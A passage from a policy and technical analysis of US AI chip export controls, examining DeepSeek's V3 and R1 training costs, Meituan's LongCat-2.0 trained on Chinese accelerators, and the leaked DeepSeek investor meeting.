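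The evidence that Megaspeed bought the chips is much stronger than the evidence that it diverted them. Whether any of this was illegal depends on where the chips went and who controls Megaspeed. If it sent chips to China without a licence, that was smuggling. If it kept them in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese customers, BIS's old position suggests that this was legal at the time. If Megaspeed were part of a Chinese company, its suppliers would have needed licences even for chips that never left Southeast Asia. The law firm Morrison Foerster considers the November rule's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements open to challenge.

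### Whether the controls bind

Prices suggest that the controls bind, meaning that Chinese labs would have more computing power without them. The Financial Times found that smuggled B200 servers cost about 50% more in China than B200 servers in the United States, even though they came without Nvidia's support. Companies also bought around a million H20s in 2024, which they probably would not have done if H100s had been available at a similar price.

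But a 50% premium is modest for something the United States is trying to deny China altogether. The premium was probably low partly because labs could rent the same chips abroad, so few had to pay whatever smugglers asked. If so, the November rule should raise the price of smuggled chips in 2027.

It is harder to show that the controls make Chinese models worse. The rules got stricter between 2022 and 2025, yet Epoch AI's estimate of the lag fell from 14 months to about eight over roughly the same period. The lag might have shrunk even faster without the controls, but nobody can observe that. Clearing the H200, which is nearly seven times as fast as the H20, would have been a good test if Beijing had not limited purchases and many of the chips had not arrived too recently to affect the models released in 2026.

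### The case that the controls hold China back

McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations considers a scenario in which China buys three million H200s. These would be equivalent to three million H100s, which is more than three times what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 and about three times what Epoch thinks Huawei could make in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. On these figures, whether the US allows such sales matters much more to China's total AI computing power than anything Huawei does in the next two years.

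China is unlikely to get three million chips under the current rule, though. Nvidia said in October 2025 that it had sold about four million chips of the H100 and H200 generation outside China. Even if all of those had been H200s for American customers, the 50% cap would have limited China to two million. That weakens the argument that the H200 policy is a disaster, but not the argument that removing the controls entirely would give China much more compute.

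The CSIS study of DeepSeek offers one reason why the effects have been slow to appear. High-Flyer had its 10,000 Nvidia chips before the first rule, and DeepSeek used them for its early work. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. He was in a good position to know, but he would probably have wanted more chips under any policy, as American labs do, so his complaint doesn't show how much of the lag comes from the controls.

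### The case that they speed China up

In a January 2025 piece for the Brookings Institution, John Villasenor argued that DeepSeek's success showed the limits of the controls, partly because scarcity had pushed its engineers to get more out of each chip. His best evidence is that DeepSeek's models came close to the frontier with far less hardware than the American labs had. But DeepSeek published many of its methods, and American labs could apply them to ten times as much compute, so scarcity may have made DeepSeek more efficient without leaving it better off overall.

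Nvidia argues that the controls push Chinese buyers toward domestic chips. Huang called the controls a failure in May 2025 and said they had given Chinese chipmakers more energy and government support. Nvidia loses money from the controls, so it is not neutral, but the sales figures support its argument. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times its level a year earlier. Huawei's shipments in China nearly doubled between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while Nvidia's fell by almost half. Every lab that moves to Huawei also helps to fix Huawei's software, which reduces one of Nvidia's main advantages, its better software.

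However, Beijing wanted Chinese chips regardless of the controls. It set up a national fund for the chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first of these rules, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 just after Washington had allowed them again. Huawei also already has more customers than it can supply, and more demand won't lead to more accelerators unless it gets more HBM. HBM is scarce partly because of the controls on memory and tools.

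Nvidia's argument is therefore stronger against the controls on accelerators, which send customers to Huawei, than against those on memory and tools, which limit what Huawei can sell. The argument would get stronger if CXMT learned to make HBM in volume, because Huawei could then fill the orders Nvidia had lost. Blocking the H200 would then deprive China of less computing power and bring Huawei more revenue.

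## DeepSeek V3 and R1: what a lab with few chips could do

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a model it had trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, the chips with slowed chip-to-chip links. DeepSeek put the training cost at about $5.6 million. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1.

CSIS recounts that within a week DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and Nvidia had lost around $600 billion of its market value in a single day. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". DeepSeek seemed to have disproved the common assumption that a leading model required an enormous stock of the best chips.

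### How V3 saved computing power

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion on any one token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. In each of 58 layers, most of the parameters belong to small networks called experts. One expert processes every token, and a router picks eight of the other 256 for each token. According to Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, training V3 took 250 billion operations per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters on every token. According to *DeepSeek Ups the Open Weights Ante*, V3 beat that model on key benchmarks after training with less than a tenth of the chip time.

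V3's second saving is in memory. As a model generates text, it uses information about every earlier token, which it stores to avoid recalculating it. In long conversations this stored information fills much of the chip's memory. V3 compresses it to 70 KB per token, compared with Llama's 516 KB, so a 100,000-token document takes 7 GB instead of 52 GB. The compression adds some arithmetic and helps mainly when the model is generating text, so it reduced the cost of running V3 more than the cost of training it.

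DeepSeek also did most of V3's training arithmetic on 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. They take half the memory, and an H800 can process them about twice as fast. But an 8-bit number has at most 256 possible values, so if one number in a group is huge, stretching the scale to fit it can round the small ones to zero. DeepSeek used a separate scale for every 128 intermediate results and every 128-by-128 block of parameters, so that an extreme value affects only its own group. In trials on models with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters, Zhao and colleagues found that this method reduced accuracy by less than 0.25%.

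The slow links were a harder problem, because V3's experts sit on different chips and the tokens have to travel between them. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimates this traffic at about 10^20 bytes over the 14.8 trillion tokens of V3's training data. Each token is a list of 7,168 two-byte numbers, and it goes to eight experts in each of 58 layers. The network between servers carries about 50 GB a second per chip, so just sending the tokens to the experts would take 11 days. The results also have to come back, and the whole exchange happens again when the software adjusts the parameters. Communication could easily have taken longer than the training run.

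DeepSeek reduced this traffic by changing the model. Even on the H800, the links between the eight chips in a server are about four times as fast as the network between servers. DeepSeek therefore spread the experts over eight servers and sent each token to experts on at most four of those servers. A token crosses the slower network once for each server, and the chips there pass it to one another over the faster links.

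DeepSeek then hid much of the remaining delay with scheduling software called DualPipe, which has the chips calculate on one batch of text while they exchange data for another. Handling this communication took up to 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 away from the model's arithmetic.

### Checking the training run

Training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. For V3 that gives

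6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million for the whole of pre-training. With 2,048 chips, that takes 54 days. Each chip must then have averaged

3.3 × 10^24 / (2.66 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 343 trillion operations a second

which is 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. Zhao and colleagues measured 385 trillion, or 39%. The two figures differ because the rule of six leaves out the work of comparing each token with earlier ones. Using their 250 billion operations per token instead of 222 billion raises the total to 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP and the average speed to 386 trillion, almost exactly what they measured.

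DeepSeek used another 124,000 chip-hours to train V3 to handle longer texts and to post-train it, for a total of 2.788 million. Epoch AI calculated a lower utilisation of 23%, mainly because it compared the chips' speed with their 8-bit peak. It saw no evidence that DeepSeek had under-reported its costs, and thought the run was, if anything, expensive for a model of this design.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of secretly using banned H100s. CSIS cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who replied that many of V3's features make most sense for chips with slow links. That is good evidence that V3 was designed for such chips, though it doesn't rule out that DeepSeek had H100s as well.

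### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The famous $5.576 million figure is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek said the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, algorithms and data. The figure also excludes salaries, and DeepSeek's parent company owned chips instead of renting them all by the hour.

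The experiments behind V3 probably cost much more than its final training run. The largest model in the 8-bit trials had 230 billion parameters. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek's earlier V2, which is about that size, took 155 billion operations per token. At that rate, one trial on a trillion tokens would use about 4% of V3's training compute, and a comparison needs at least two trials. DeepSeek also had to test its other ideas, including the ones that failed.

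If final runs took about the same share of DeepSeek's research compute budget as at the three labs Denain and Wu studied, that budget was $25 million to $58 million.

DeepSeek's chips cost far more than that. CSIS cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent $1.63 billion on servers and had about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s. Together these would have the computing power of about 28,000 H100s. The estimate relies on anonymous sources, but if it is roughly right, the 2,048 chips in the V3 run were a small part of what the company could use. DeepSeek still had fewer chips than its biggest rivals, some of which had clusters of more than 100,000.

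The $5.6 million is best compared with the cost of the final training run of a similar American model. In an essay reproduced in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He judged DeepSeek's model to be close to American models seven to ten months older.

Some of the difference in cost comes from that delay, because training gets cheaper every year. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three a year, or 1.9 to 2.5 over seven to ten months. If the American model cost $30 million, this trend alone would cut that to between $12 million and $16 million. V3 still cost only a third to a half as much. DeepSeek's engineers had done very well, but this difference was far smaller than the one between $5.6 million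 and the billions that American labs were spending on data centres.

### How R1 learned to reason

OpenAI had shown o1 in September 2024. It said that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, but it did not publish the training method and hid the model's full reasoning from users. DeepSeek published its training method along with R1.

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) started with V3 after pre-training and gave it problems whose answers a program could check. In mathematics, the program compared the model's final answer with the correct one. In coding, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. They didn't show the model how to reason, and the program didn't check its intermediate steps.

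The model attempted each problem 16 times. Each attempt *i* got a reward rᵢ, and the training software turned the rewards into scores relative to the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the 16 rewards) / (their standard deviation)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0, and four of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The software then adjusts the parameters to make tokens in correct attempts more likely and tokens in wrong attempts less likely, while limiting how much the model can change in each update. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing about correctness from that problem, so training needs problems that the model solves only some of the time.

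DeepSeek calls this method group relative policy optimisation. The usual alternative is to train a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how well each attempt will turn out. Comparing attempts with one another makes the second model unnecessary.

Over 10,400 training steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. Late in training, it started using the word "wait" far more often when reconsidering a step.

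The output of this model, R1-Zero, was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3 and trained it on a few thousand cleaned-up examples of reasoning, followed by more reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 correct solutions, added 200,000 examples of other tasks such as writing, and trained V3 on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning made the model more helpful and less likely to produce harmful answers.

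| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 (December 2024 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39% | 80% | 79% |
| Codeforces (competitive programming, rating) | 1,134 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 59% | 72% | 76% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 42% | 49% | 49% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 50% | 53% | 62% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 25% | 30% | 47% |

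R1 improved on V3 most in competition mathematics and programming, where answers can be checked quickly. It improved much less at fixing software bugs. Guo and colleagues explain that they had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because tests of real software take a long time to run. o1 answered many more factual questions correctly than R1. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble using that version of o1 from mainland China.

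All this took 147,000 chip-hours, about 5% of what V3 had needed. At $2 an hour, that is $294,000. DeepSeek first gave this figure when Nature published the R1 paper, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. It is even easier to misread than the $5.6 million, because it leaves out the cost of training V3 and of earlier experiments on a smaller model. Epoch AI had guessed about $1 million, partly because it assumed DeepSeek had the model make many more attempts than it did.

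### How long o1's method stayed secret

R1 came out a little over four months (130 days) after OpenAI first showed o1. DeepSeek must have had a working method even sooner, since it used an early R1 model in V3's post-training and published the V3 report on 27 December 2024, three and a half months after o1 was shown. Alibaba had also released a preview of a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, by the end of 2024.

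The final training took very little of that time. On 512 chips, training R1-Zero took about eight days and R1's reinforcement learning took a little over three. DeepSeek could use the rest to find a method that worked, prepare problems and train V3. It also had a head start, because it had published its reinforcement learning method in earlier work on mathematics.

Some people suspected DeepSeek of training on o1's answers. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face can't rule this out, but he says in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that other labs' replications suggest reinforcement learning was enough.

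The gap of only four months between o1 and R1 counts against the idea that undisclosed methods explain why Chinese labs are behind. But o1's method was unusually easy to uncover, because OpenAI had shown that it worked and roughly what kind of method it was, and the recipe turned out to be simple. A better way of filtering training data would be harder to uncover, because other labs might not know it existed. OpenAI had also been developing o1 for some time before September 2024, so its actual lead was longer than four months.

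DeepSeek's results suggest why OpenAI hid o1's reasoning. As Epoch AI points out, training on a fairly small set of worked solutions is enough to turn a good base model into a competent reasoning model. Publishing o1's full reasoning would have given rivals such solutions.

### Whether the chips mattered

In January 2025 some people concluded that clever engineering mattered more than chips. John Villasenor argued in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) that scarcity had pushed DeepSeek's engineers to be efficient, which fits that conclusion.

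V3 supports this only in part. DeepSeek limited each token to four servers because its links were slow, and did some of its work on scheduling for the same reason. But these measures mostly recovered speed that H100s would have provided, so they gave DeepSeek little advantage over a lab with better chips. The mixture of experts, the compressed memory and the 8-bit arithmetic are useful to any lab. A shortage of chips may have encouraged DeepSeek to develop them, but so might its origins in trading. CSIS notes that high-frequency trading firms, which compete to react nanoseconds faster, are obsessed with getting more out of their computers, and that American AI labs recruit from them for this reason.

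R1 is stronger evidence for Villasenor's side. It matched o1 on several tests after less than two weeks of reinforcement learning, for which DeepSeek used a quarter of the chips it had used for V3. More chips would probably not have let DeepSeek release R1 much earlier, except by speeding up the experiments that came first.

Amodei drew the opposite conclusion from the same models, arguing that the controls were slowing DeepSeek down and that the United States should keep them. He had a commercial interest in that position, but CSIS also concluded that chips still mattered, because labs spend the savings from cheaper training on better models.

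DeepSeek's engineers also said they had wanted more chips. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they built for V3 could connect up to 16,384 chips, but that "due to policy and regulatory constraints" they installed just over 2,000. The larger number follows from the type of switch they chose, so it doesn't prove that DeepSeek planned to buy that many. With all 16,384, it could have trained V3 in about a week, or trained a model with eight times the compute, about 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, in the same 54 days. Liang had said in 2023 that his company always wanted to run larger experiments and so tried to get as much computing power as possible.

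The two sides were partly answering different questions. DeepSeek showed that a very good team can use a fraction of other labs' chips to match what those labs have already demonstrated, but not that it can reach new results first. There is also no sign that DeepSeek has gained on the leaders since. Epoch AI put it about six months behind the best American labs in January 2025, judging by V3, and CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. The two estimates use different methods, so the lag may not have grown.

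## Meituan's LongCat: training a large model on Chinese chips

DeepSeek trained V3 on Nvidia chips. After R1's success, Chinese officials encouraged the company to use Huawei's Ascend chips for its next model, R2, but the attempt reportedly failed. A year later Meituan, the food-delivery company, released a model as large as DeepSeek's biggest and said it had trained the model entirely on Chinese accelerators.

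### DeepSeek's trouble with Ascend

The Financial Times broke the story of R2 in August 2025. Its three sources said persistent technical problems made DeepSeek go back to Nvidia chips for training, according to insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* (2025). DeepSeek kept the Huawei chips for inference (running a finished model). The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* recounts that Huawei sent engineers to help, but the team still couldn't complete a successful training run. SemiWiki's *Difficulties training the start-up’s latest model with Huawei’s Ascend chips* lists the weaknesses the newspaper found in Huawei's products: unstable chips, slow links between them, and inferior software.

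All these accounts repeat one newspaper report with anonymous sources, but the report is believable because Meituan later described dealing with hardware failures and communication faults on its own Chinese cluster.

Ascends could still be used for training, despite the failure. Two months earlier, Peng had described in the newsletter Recode China AI how Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on more than 6,000 of them. But Huawei had written the chips' software and knew its faults better than any customer did. DeepSeek also had little time to learn, since it had released R1 in January and reportedly planned to launch R2 in May.

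### What Meituan says it did

Meituan had more time. It began adapting its software to Chinese chips in 2023, according to 王 in *美团开源万亿参数大模型 LongCat-2.0，五万卡国产算力全流程训练*. It opened a preview of LongCat-2.0 on 24 April 2026, the day DeepSeek released its V4 preview, and launched the full model on 30 June.

Meituan's model card, *LongCat-2.0*, describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which about 48 billion are active on an average token. Meituan pre-trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens. According to the launch statement, reported by 杨 (2026) in *训练全程由国产芯片完成，美团万亿级参数大模型 LongCat-2.0 发布*, the training cluster had 50,000 Chinese chips. An industry source told GMT8 Press (2026) that it had 50,000 to 60,000.

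Meituan hasn't named its chip supplier. But Shen (2026), in *Meituan debuts China’s biggest AI model trained on local chips*, points out that the company used HCCL, Huawei's software for exchanging data between chips, so the chips were almost certainly Huawei's Ascends. Meituan's claim covers the full training run and the model's large-scale deployment, but not the earlier experiments, which it could have run on any hardware.

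### Checking the numbers

The rule of six operations per active parameter for each token gives

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

or three times as much as V3 needed. If all 1.6 trillion parameters had been active on every token, the total would have been 33 times higher.

Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, estimates that the run took about 33 days. The estimate assumes the chips were Huawei's older 910Bs and reached 30% of their rated speed while working, the figure Huawei reported for its Pangu Ultra run. It also assumes the cluster made progress only 40–75% of the time and lost the rest to failures, restarts and delays.

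The 910B has one of the 910C's two dies, so its rated speed should be about 375 trillion operations a second. If *u* is the share of time in which the cluster makes progress, the run takes

1.0 × 10^25 / (50,000 × 375 trillion × 0.30 × *u*) seconds

With *u* at 63%, that is 33 days. Cunningham's range for *u* gives anything from 28 to 52 days.

Meituan's other figures fit this. 杨 reports a steady pace of more than a trillion tokens a day, so 35 trillion tokens would take less than 35 days. Tabbit's *LongCat-2.0 Official Technical Blog* (2026), a summary of Meituan's engineering notes, puts the duration at more than a month. But all these figures come from Meituan, so their agreement shows that its account is consistent but doesn't confirm it.

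| | DeepSeek V3 | LongCat-2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 37 billion | 48 billion |
| Training tokens | 14.8 trillion | 35 trillion |
| Pre-training compute | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chips | 2,048 H800s | 50,000 Chinese chips |
| Duration | 54 days | about 33 days (estimate) |
| Average speed per chip, operations a second | 343 trillion | 71 trillion |
| Share of rated 16-bit speed | 35% | 19%, if the chips were 910Bs |

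Each of Meituan's chips did about a fifth as much useful work as one of DeepSeek's H800s. About 10,000 H800s could therefore have trained LongCat in the same time, if DeepSeek's efficiency had stayed the same on a larger cluster.

### Which chips Meituan used

Memory is the best clue to which chip Meituan used. Meituan said each chip had less memory than an H800, which has 80 GB, and that memory was the main bottleneck. Cunningham, who reports this, argues that it rules out the 910C (128 GB) and the 950 series (at least 112 GB). The 950DT also came too late, since it was still two months from going live on Huawei's cloud when China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* described it in summer 2026. That leaves the 910B (64 GB) or a similar chip from another Chinese company.

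Many people in China's AI community think Meituan used 910Cs anyway. XYZ Labs' *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs* explains that the 910C has 64 GB for each of its two dies, so the memory would fit if Meituan's engineers counted each die as a separate chip. The cluster's layout supports this reading. Meituan grouped its servers into superpods of up to 48 machines, and Huawei's 910C supernode also has 48 servers, with eight accelerators each.

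If Meituan counted each die as a chip, its 50,000 chips were 25,000 910Cs. These would have the same total speed as 50,000 910Bs, so the 33-day estimate would still hold. If it had 50,000 complete 910Cs, they ran at only about 9% of their rated speed.

In either case, the chips' main components may have been made outside mainland China. Meituan must have had its cluster by early 2026 to have a preview ready in April. TSMC could have made nearly all the dies in the Ascend chips that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025, and most of the stockpiled memory came from Samsung. LongCat is therefore good evidence about Huawei's designs and software and about Meituan's engineers, but weak evidence about whether SMIC and CXMT can supply the dies and memory for such a cluster.

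### Making up for weak hardware

Much of LongCat's design reduces computation. Its router can send a token to experts that pass it on unchanged. Easy tokens, such as a variable name in a program, use more of these experts than hard ones do, so the number of active parameters varies from 33 billion to 56 billion.

Meituan had already used empty experts in its previous model. The *LongCat-Flash Technical Report* (2025) also describes a shortcut in each layer that lets the chips keep calculating while tokens travel to the experts. Meituan changed the model itself to make this delay easier to hide, whereas DeepSeek had hidden the same kind of delay mainly through scheduling.

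LongCat also has a table of 135 billion parameters that stores information about common sequences of up to five tokens. Looking up a sequence takes much less arithmetic than working out its meaning in the model's layers. But the table uses memory, which the cluster was short of, so Meituan had to develop a way to spread it over many chips.

Long documents cause another problem, because a standard model compares each token with every earlier one. LongCat instead selects the earlier tokens most likely to matter and ignores the rest. The same tokens tend to matter in neighbouring layers, so several layers can share one selection.

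Other measures changed how the cluster ran rather than the model itself. Meituan saved memory by discarding some intermediate results and recalculating them later, which offset some of the computation it had saved elsewhere. Grouping the servers into superpods, with fast links inside each one, increased training speed by about 30%.

Meituan also had to keep faulty chips from corrupting the model. It rewrote key operations to give the same result every time, so that engineers could tell a hardware error from ordinary variation. Other software looked for accidentally flipped bits and restarted work after a failure. Meituan says training never went so wrong that it had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

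According to 杨, these efforts cut the daily failure rate by more than 70% and improved utilization of the chips' computing speed 1.5 times. Meituan didn't give a starting point for either figure, so outsiders can't tell whether its cluster became as reliable as an Nvidia one.

### Why training is harder than serving users

In a leaked transcript, DeepSeek's founder valued one Nvidia chip at four Huawei chips. Cunningham then compared Huawei's 950DT with the GB300, the version of Nvidia's B300 that comes in racks of 72, and estimated that a GB300 is worth about two 950DTs in memory, three to five in inference, and eight to ten in frontier training.

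Writing an answer depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the GB300 has only about twice as much as the 950DT. Processing the prompt depends more on arithmetic, which the GB300 does about five times as fast. For inference as a whole, the GB300 is therefore usually between two and five times as fast as the 950DT.

Serving is also easy to divide, because a company can run many separate copies of a model, each on its own group of chips. If one group breaks down, the others continue. Although the 950DT is a weaker chip than the GB300, Cunningham estimates that it uses about as much energy per token.

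In training, the chips process large batches of text at once and do far more arithmetic each time they read the parameters, so Nvidia's fivefold advantage in arithmetic applies in full. Communication and failures must account for the remaining gap, a further factor of 1.6 to 2.

Communication is a bigger problem in training because all the chips work on one model. They must combine their adjustments to it at every step, so thousands of chips may wait for the slowest. Using more chips to make up for weaker ones increases the data they exchange and the chance that one of them is slow.

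Using more chips also makes failures more frequent. If, for illustration, each chip broke down once every five years on average, a cluster of 50,000 would have about 27 breakdowns a day. A cluster of 5,500 GB300s, which could do about the same work, would have about three. A breakdown can stop the whole run, forcing the lab to restart from its last saved copy and repeat the work done since.

The eight-to-ten ratio comes from Cunningham's model of the hardware, but LongCat provides a rough check. An H800 did about five times as much work as one of Meituan's chips. A GB300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H800 on 16-bit numbers, and a 950DT should be about a third faster than a 910B. A GB300 would therefore do the work of about nine 950DTs (5 × 2.3 / 1.33), if the newer chips run as efficiently as the older ones did.

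### Ascend chips and DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek optimised V4 for Ascend chips, but it isn't clear how much of the model's training ran on them. Cunningham cites a Reuters report that some of it did, while Shen reports that V4-Pro used Chinese chips only for inference. These accounts may differ less than they seem to, because a model in reinforcement learning spends most of its time generating answers, which is the same work as inference. DeepSeek could therefore have done much of V4's post-training on the chips it used for inference. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek's reported allocation of 16,000 Huawei accelerators could handle both post-training and inference, and finds no evidence that V4's pre-training ran on Ascends.

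Post-training on Ascends is possible. The Shenzhen government says that a Huawei-led team adjusted all the parameters of DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on a cluster of 1,000 910Cs, according to *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* (James, 2026). But *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) describes Chinese chipmakers as still struggling with training in general.

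DeepSeek has since become more committed to Huawei. On 30 September 2026 it released Ascend versions of several of its core software tools. In December it also published the code it uses to serve V4.1 Flash on Ascends, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei's hardware and software by 2028, or even 2027.

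DeepSeek's next large model, V5, should be a better test than V4. The company plans to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to unnamed industry sources cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) specifies the 950 series. DeepSeek's founder told investors that Huawei might begin delivering training chips in the last quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*.

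### Could Ascends train a Kimi K3?

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is much closer to the frontier than LongCat. Cunningham estimates that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs could pre-train a model like K3 in about 49 days, compared with five days for 50,000 GB300s.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active on each token. Moonshot hasn't disclosed how much text it trained the model on, so Cunningham assumes the same 35 trillion tokens as LongCat. The rule of six then gives 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, though Cunningham uses 2.4 × 10^25. If Moonshot trained on twice as much text, the run would take twice as long.

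The estimate also depends on how much of its rated speed the cluster averages. Finishing in 49 days requires each 950DT to average about 113 trillion operations a second, or roughly 23% of its 16-bit speed. A cluster that ran at 30% of its rated speed for three quarters of the time would reach that average. Meituan's cluster seems to have been making progress for somewhat less of the time than that. Cunningham's full range is 33 to 146 days.

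Those 49 days cover only the final pre-training run. Cunningham estimates that such runs use a fifth or less of the compute in a whole development programme, so the same 50,000 chips would need at least eight months to complete one. Cunningham suggests that 50,000 to 100,000 chips from the 950 series would be enough if a lab had them for much of a year.

Chinese chips may be harder to get than to use. According to Epoch AI's figures, Huawei could make only about 80,000 950DTs in 2026 without Chinese HBM, and other companies want those chips too.

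### How good LongCat is

In Meituan's own tests, LongCat-2.0 was about as good at programming as the leading American models of the spring. It scored 59.5% on SWE-bench Pro, a test of difficult software engineering, compared with 58.6% for GPT-5.5 and 57.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. But it trailed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at finding information on the web, answering science questions and following instructions, according to Tabbit.

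Cunningham reports, however, that independent tests put LongCat well below the frontier, at about the level of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a lightweight Google model.

If Meituan's account is true, Chinese labs can train very large models without Nvidia. But they need about five times as many chips as they would with H800s, and China has few to spare. A chip shortage can still hold a lab back by limiting how many models of this size it can train and how many experiments it can run before training each one.

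The chips are a less convincing explanation for LongCat's mediocre scores. The same calculation produces much the same model on any hardware, and LongCat had three times V3's compute. Moonshot's K3 probably had only about twice LongCat's compute, yet it came much closer to the frontier. Moonshot may have had better data, methods or researchers. Hardware could still have contributed indirectly, because the engineers who spent months keeping 50,000 unreliable chips working together could have spent that time improving the model.

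## What DeepSeek's founder told investors, and the evidence on talent

Meituan's experience suggests that a shortage of good chips can also use up good engineers' time. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, reportedly went much further in May 2026, telling investors that every visible difference between Chinese and American AI, including the difference in talent, comes down to computing power. If he is right, hardware also explains the shortages of experience and methods.

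### The leaked meeting

Liang spoke with investors for three hours and 44 minutes, and a transcript spread across Chinese social media in July. Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the transcript, according to Zhang's article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*.

The meeting almost certainly took place. *DeepSeek's financing insider information exposed* (Liu, 2026) described a four-hour investor meeting a month before the leak. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) cited a DeepSeek investor who said the transcript was genuine. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) reported that DeepSeek then suspended its next fundraising round, partly because the posts had frustrated Liang.

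The exact words and numbers are less certain. Huxiu (虎嗅网), a Chinese business site, published the text with a warning that speech-recognition software had produced it, AI had tidied it up, and the speakers weren't marked. The site hadn't heard a recording and said names and figures might be wrong.

According to Zhang, Liang said DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and used about a twentieth of their computing power. He hoped to cut the lag to three to six months. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*, describes the same document but gives the current lag as six to 18 months.

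Some of the hardware figures are also inconsistent. Liang reportedly said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.7 million H100 equivalents for OpenAI and 1.2 million for Anthropic, so DeepSeek would have had about 1/85 of OpenAI's computing power and 1/60 of Anthropic's. Liang may have been comparing only the chips each company uses for research and training. "H-series" is also vague, since it could include both the H200 and the much weaker H20.

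He also said that most of this hardware had arrived in the previous two months, which would mean DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 H-series equivalents before that. But SemiAnalysis's estimate from early 2025 implies computing power equal to about 28,000 H100s. Either that estimate was too high or Liang left some chips out. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* quotes him as saying that DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the quotation is accurate, DeepSeek has good reason not to publish a full count.

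### Why DeepSeek's models are small

Liang's most specific argument was about model size. According to 李 and 温, he said the largest model in the world activates about 800 billion parameters for each token, while the largest Chinese models activate tens of billions. American labs don't publish these figures, so outsiders can't check the 800 billion. The Chinese figure was about right at the time, though Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached 104 billion two months later.

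Liang said that training a model as large as the American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's 950s. With as much text as Meituan used for LongCat, the run would need

6 × 800 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP

At the speed Cunningham assumed for training Kimi K3, 50,000 GB300s would finish training in about five weeks, so Liang's number is sensible. The Huawei chips would take at least twice as long, because Cunningham estimates that one GB300 is equivalent to eight to ten of them for training.

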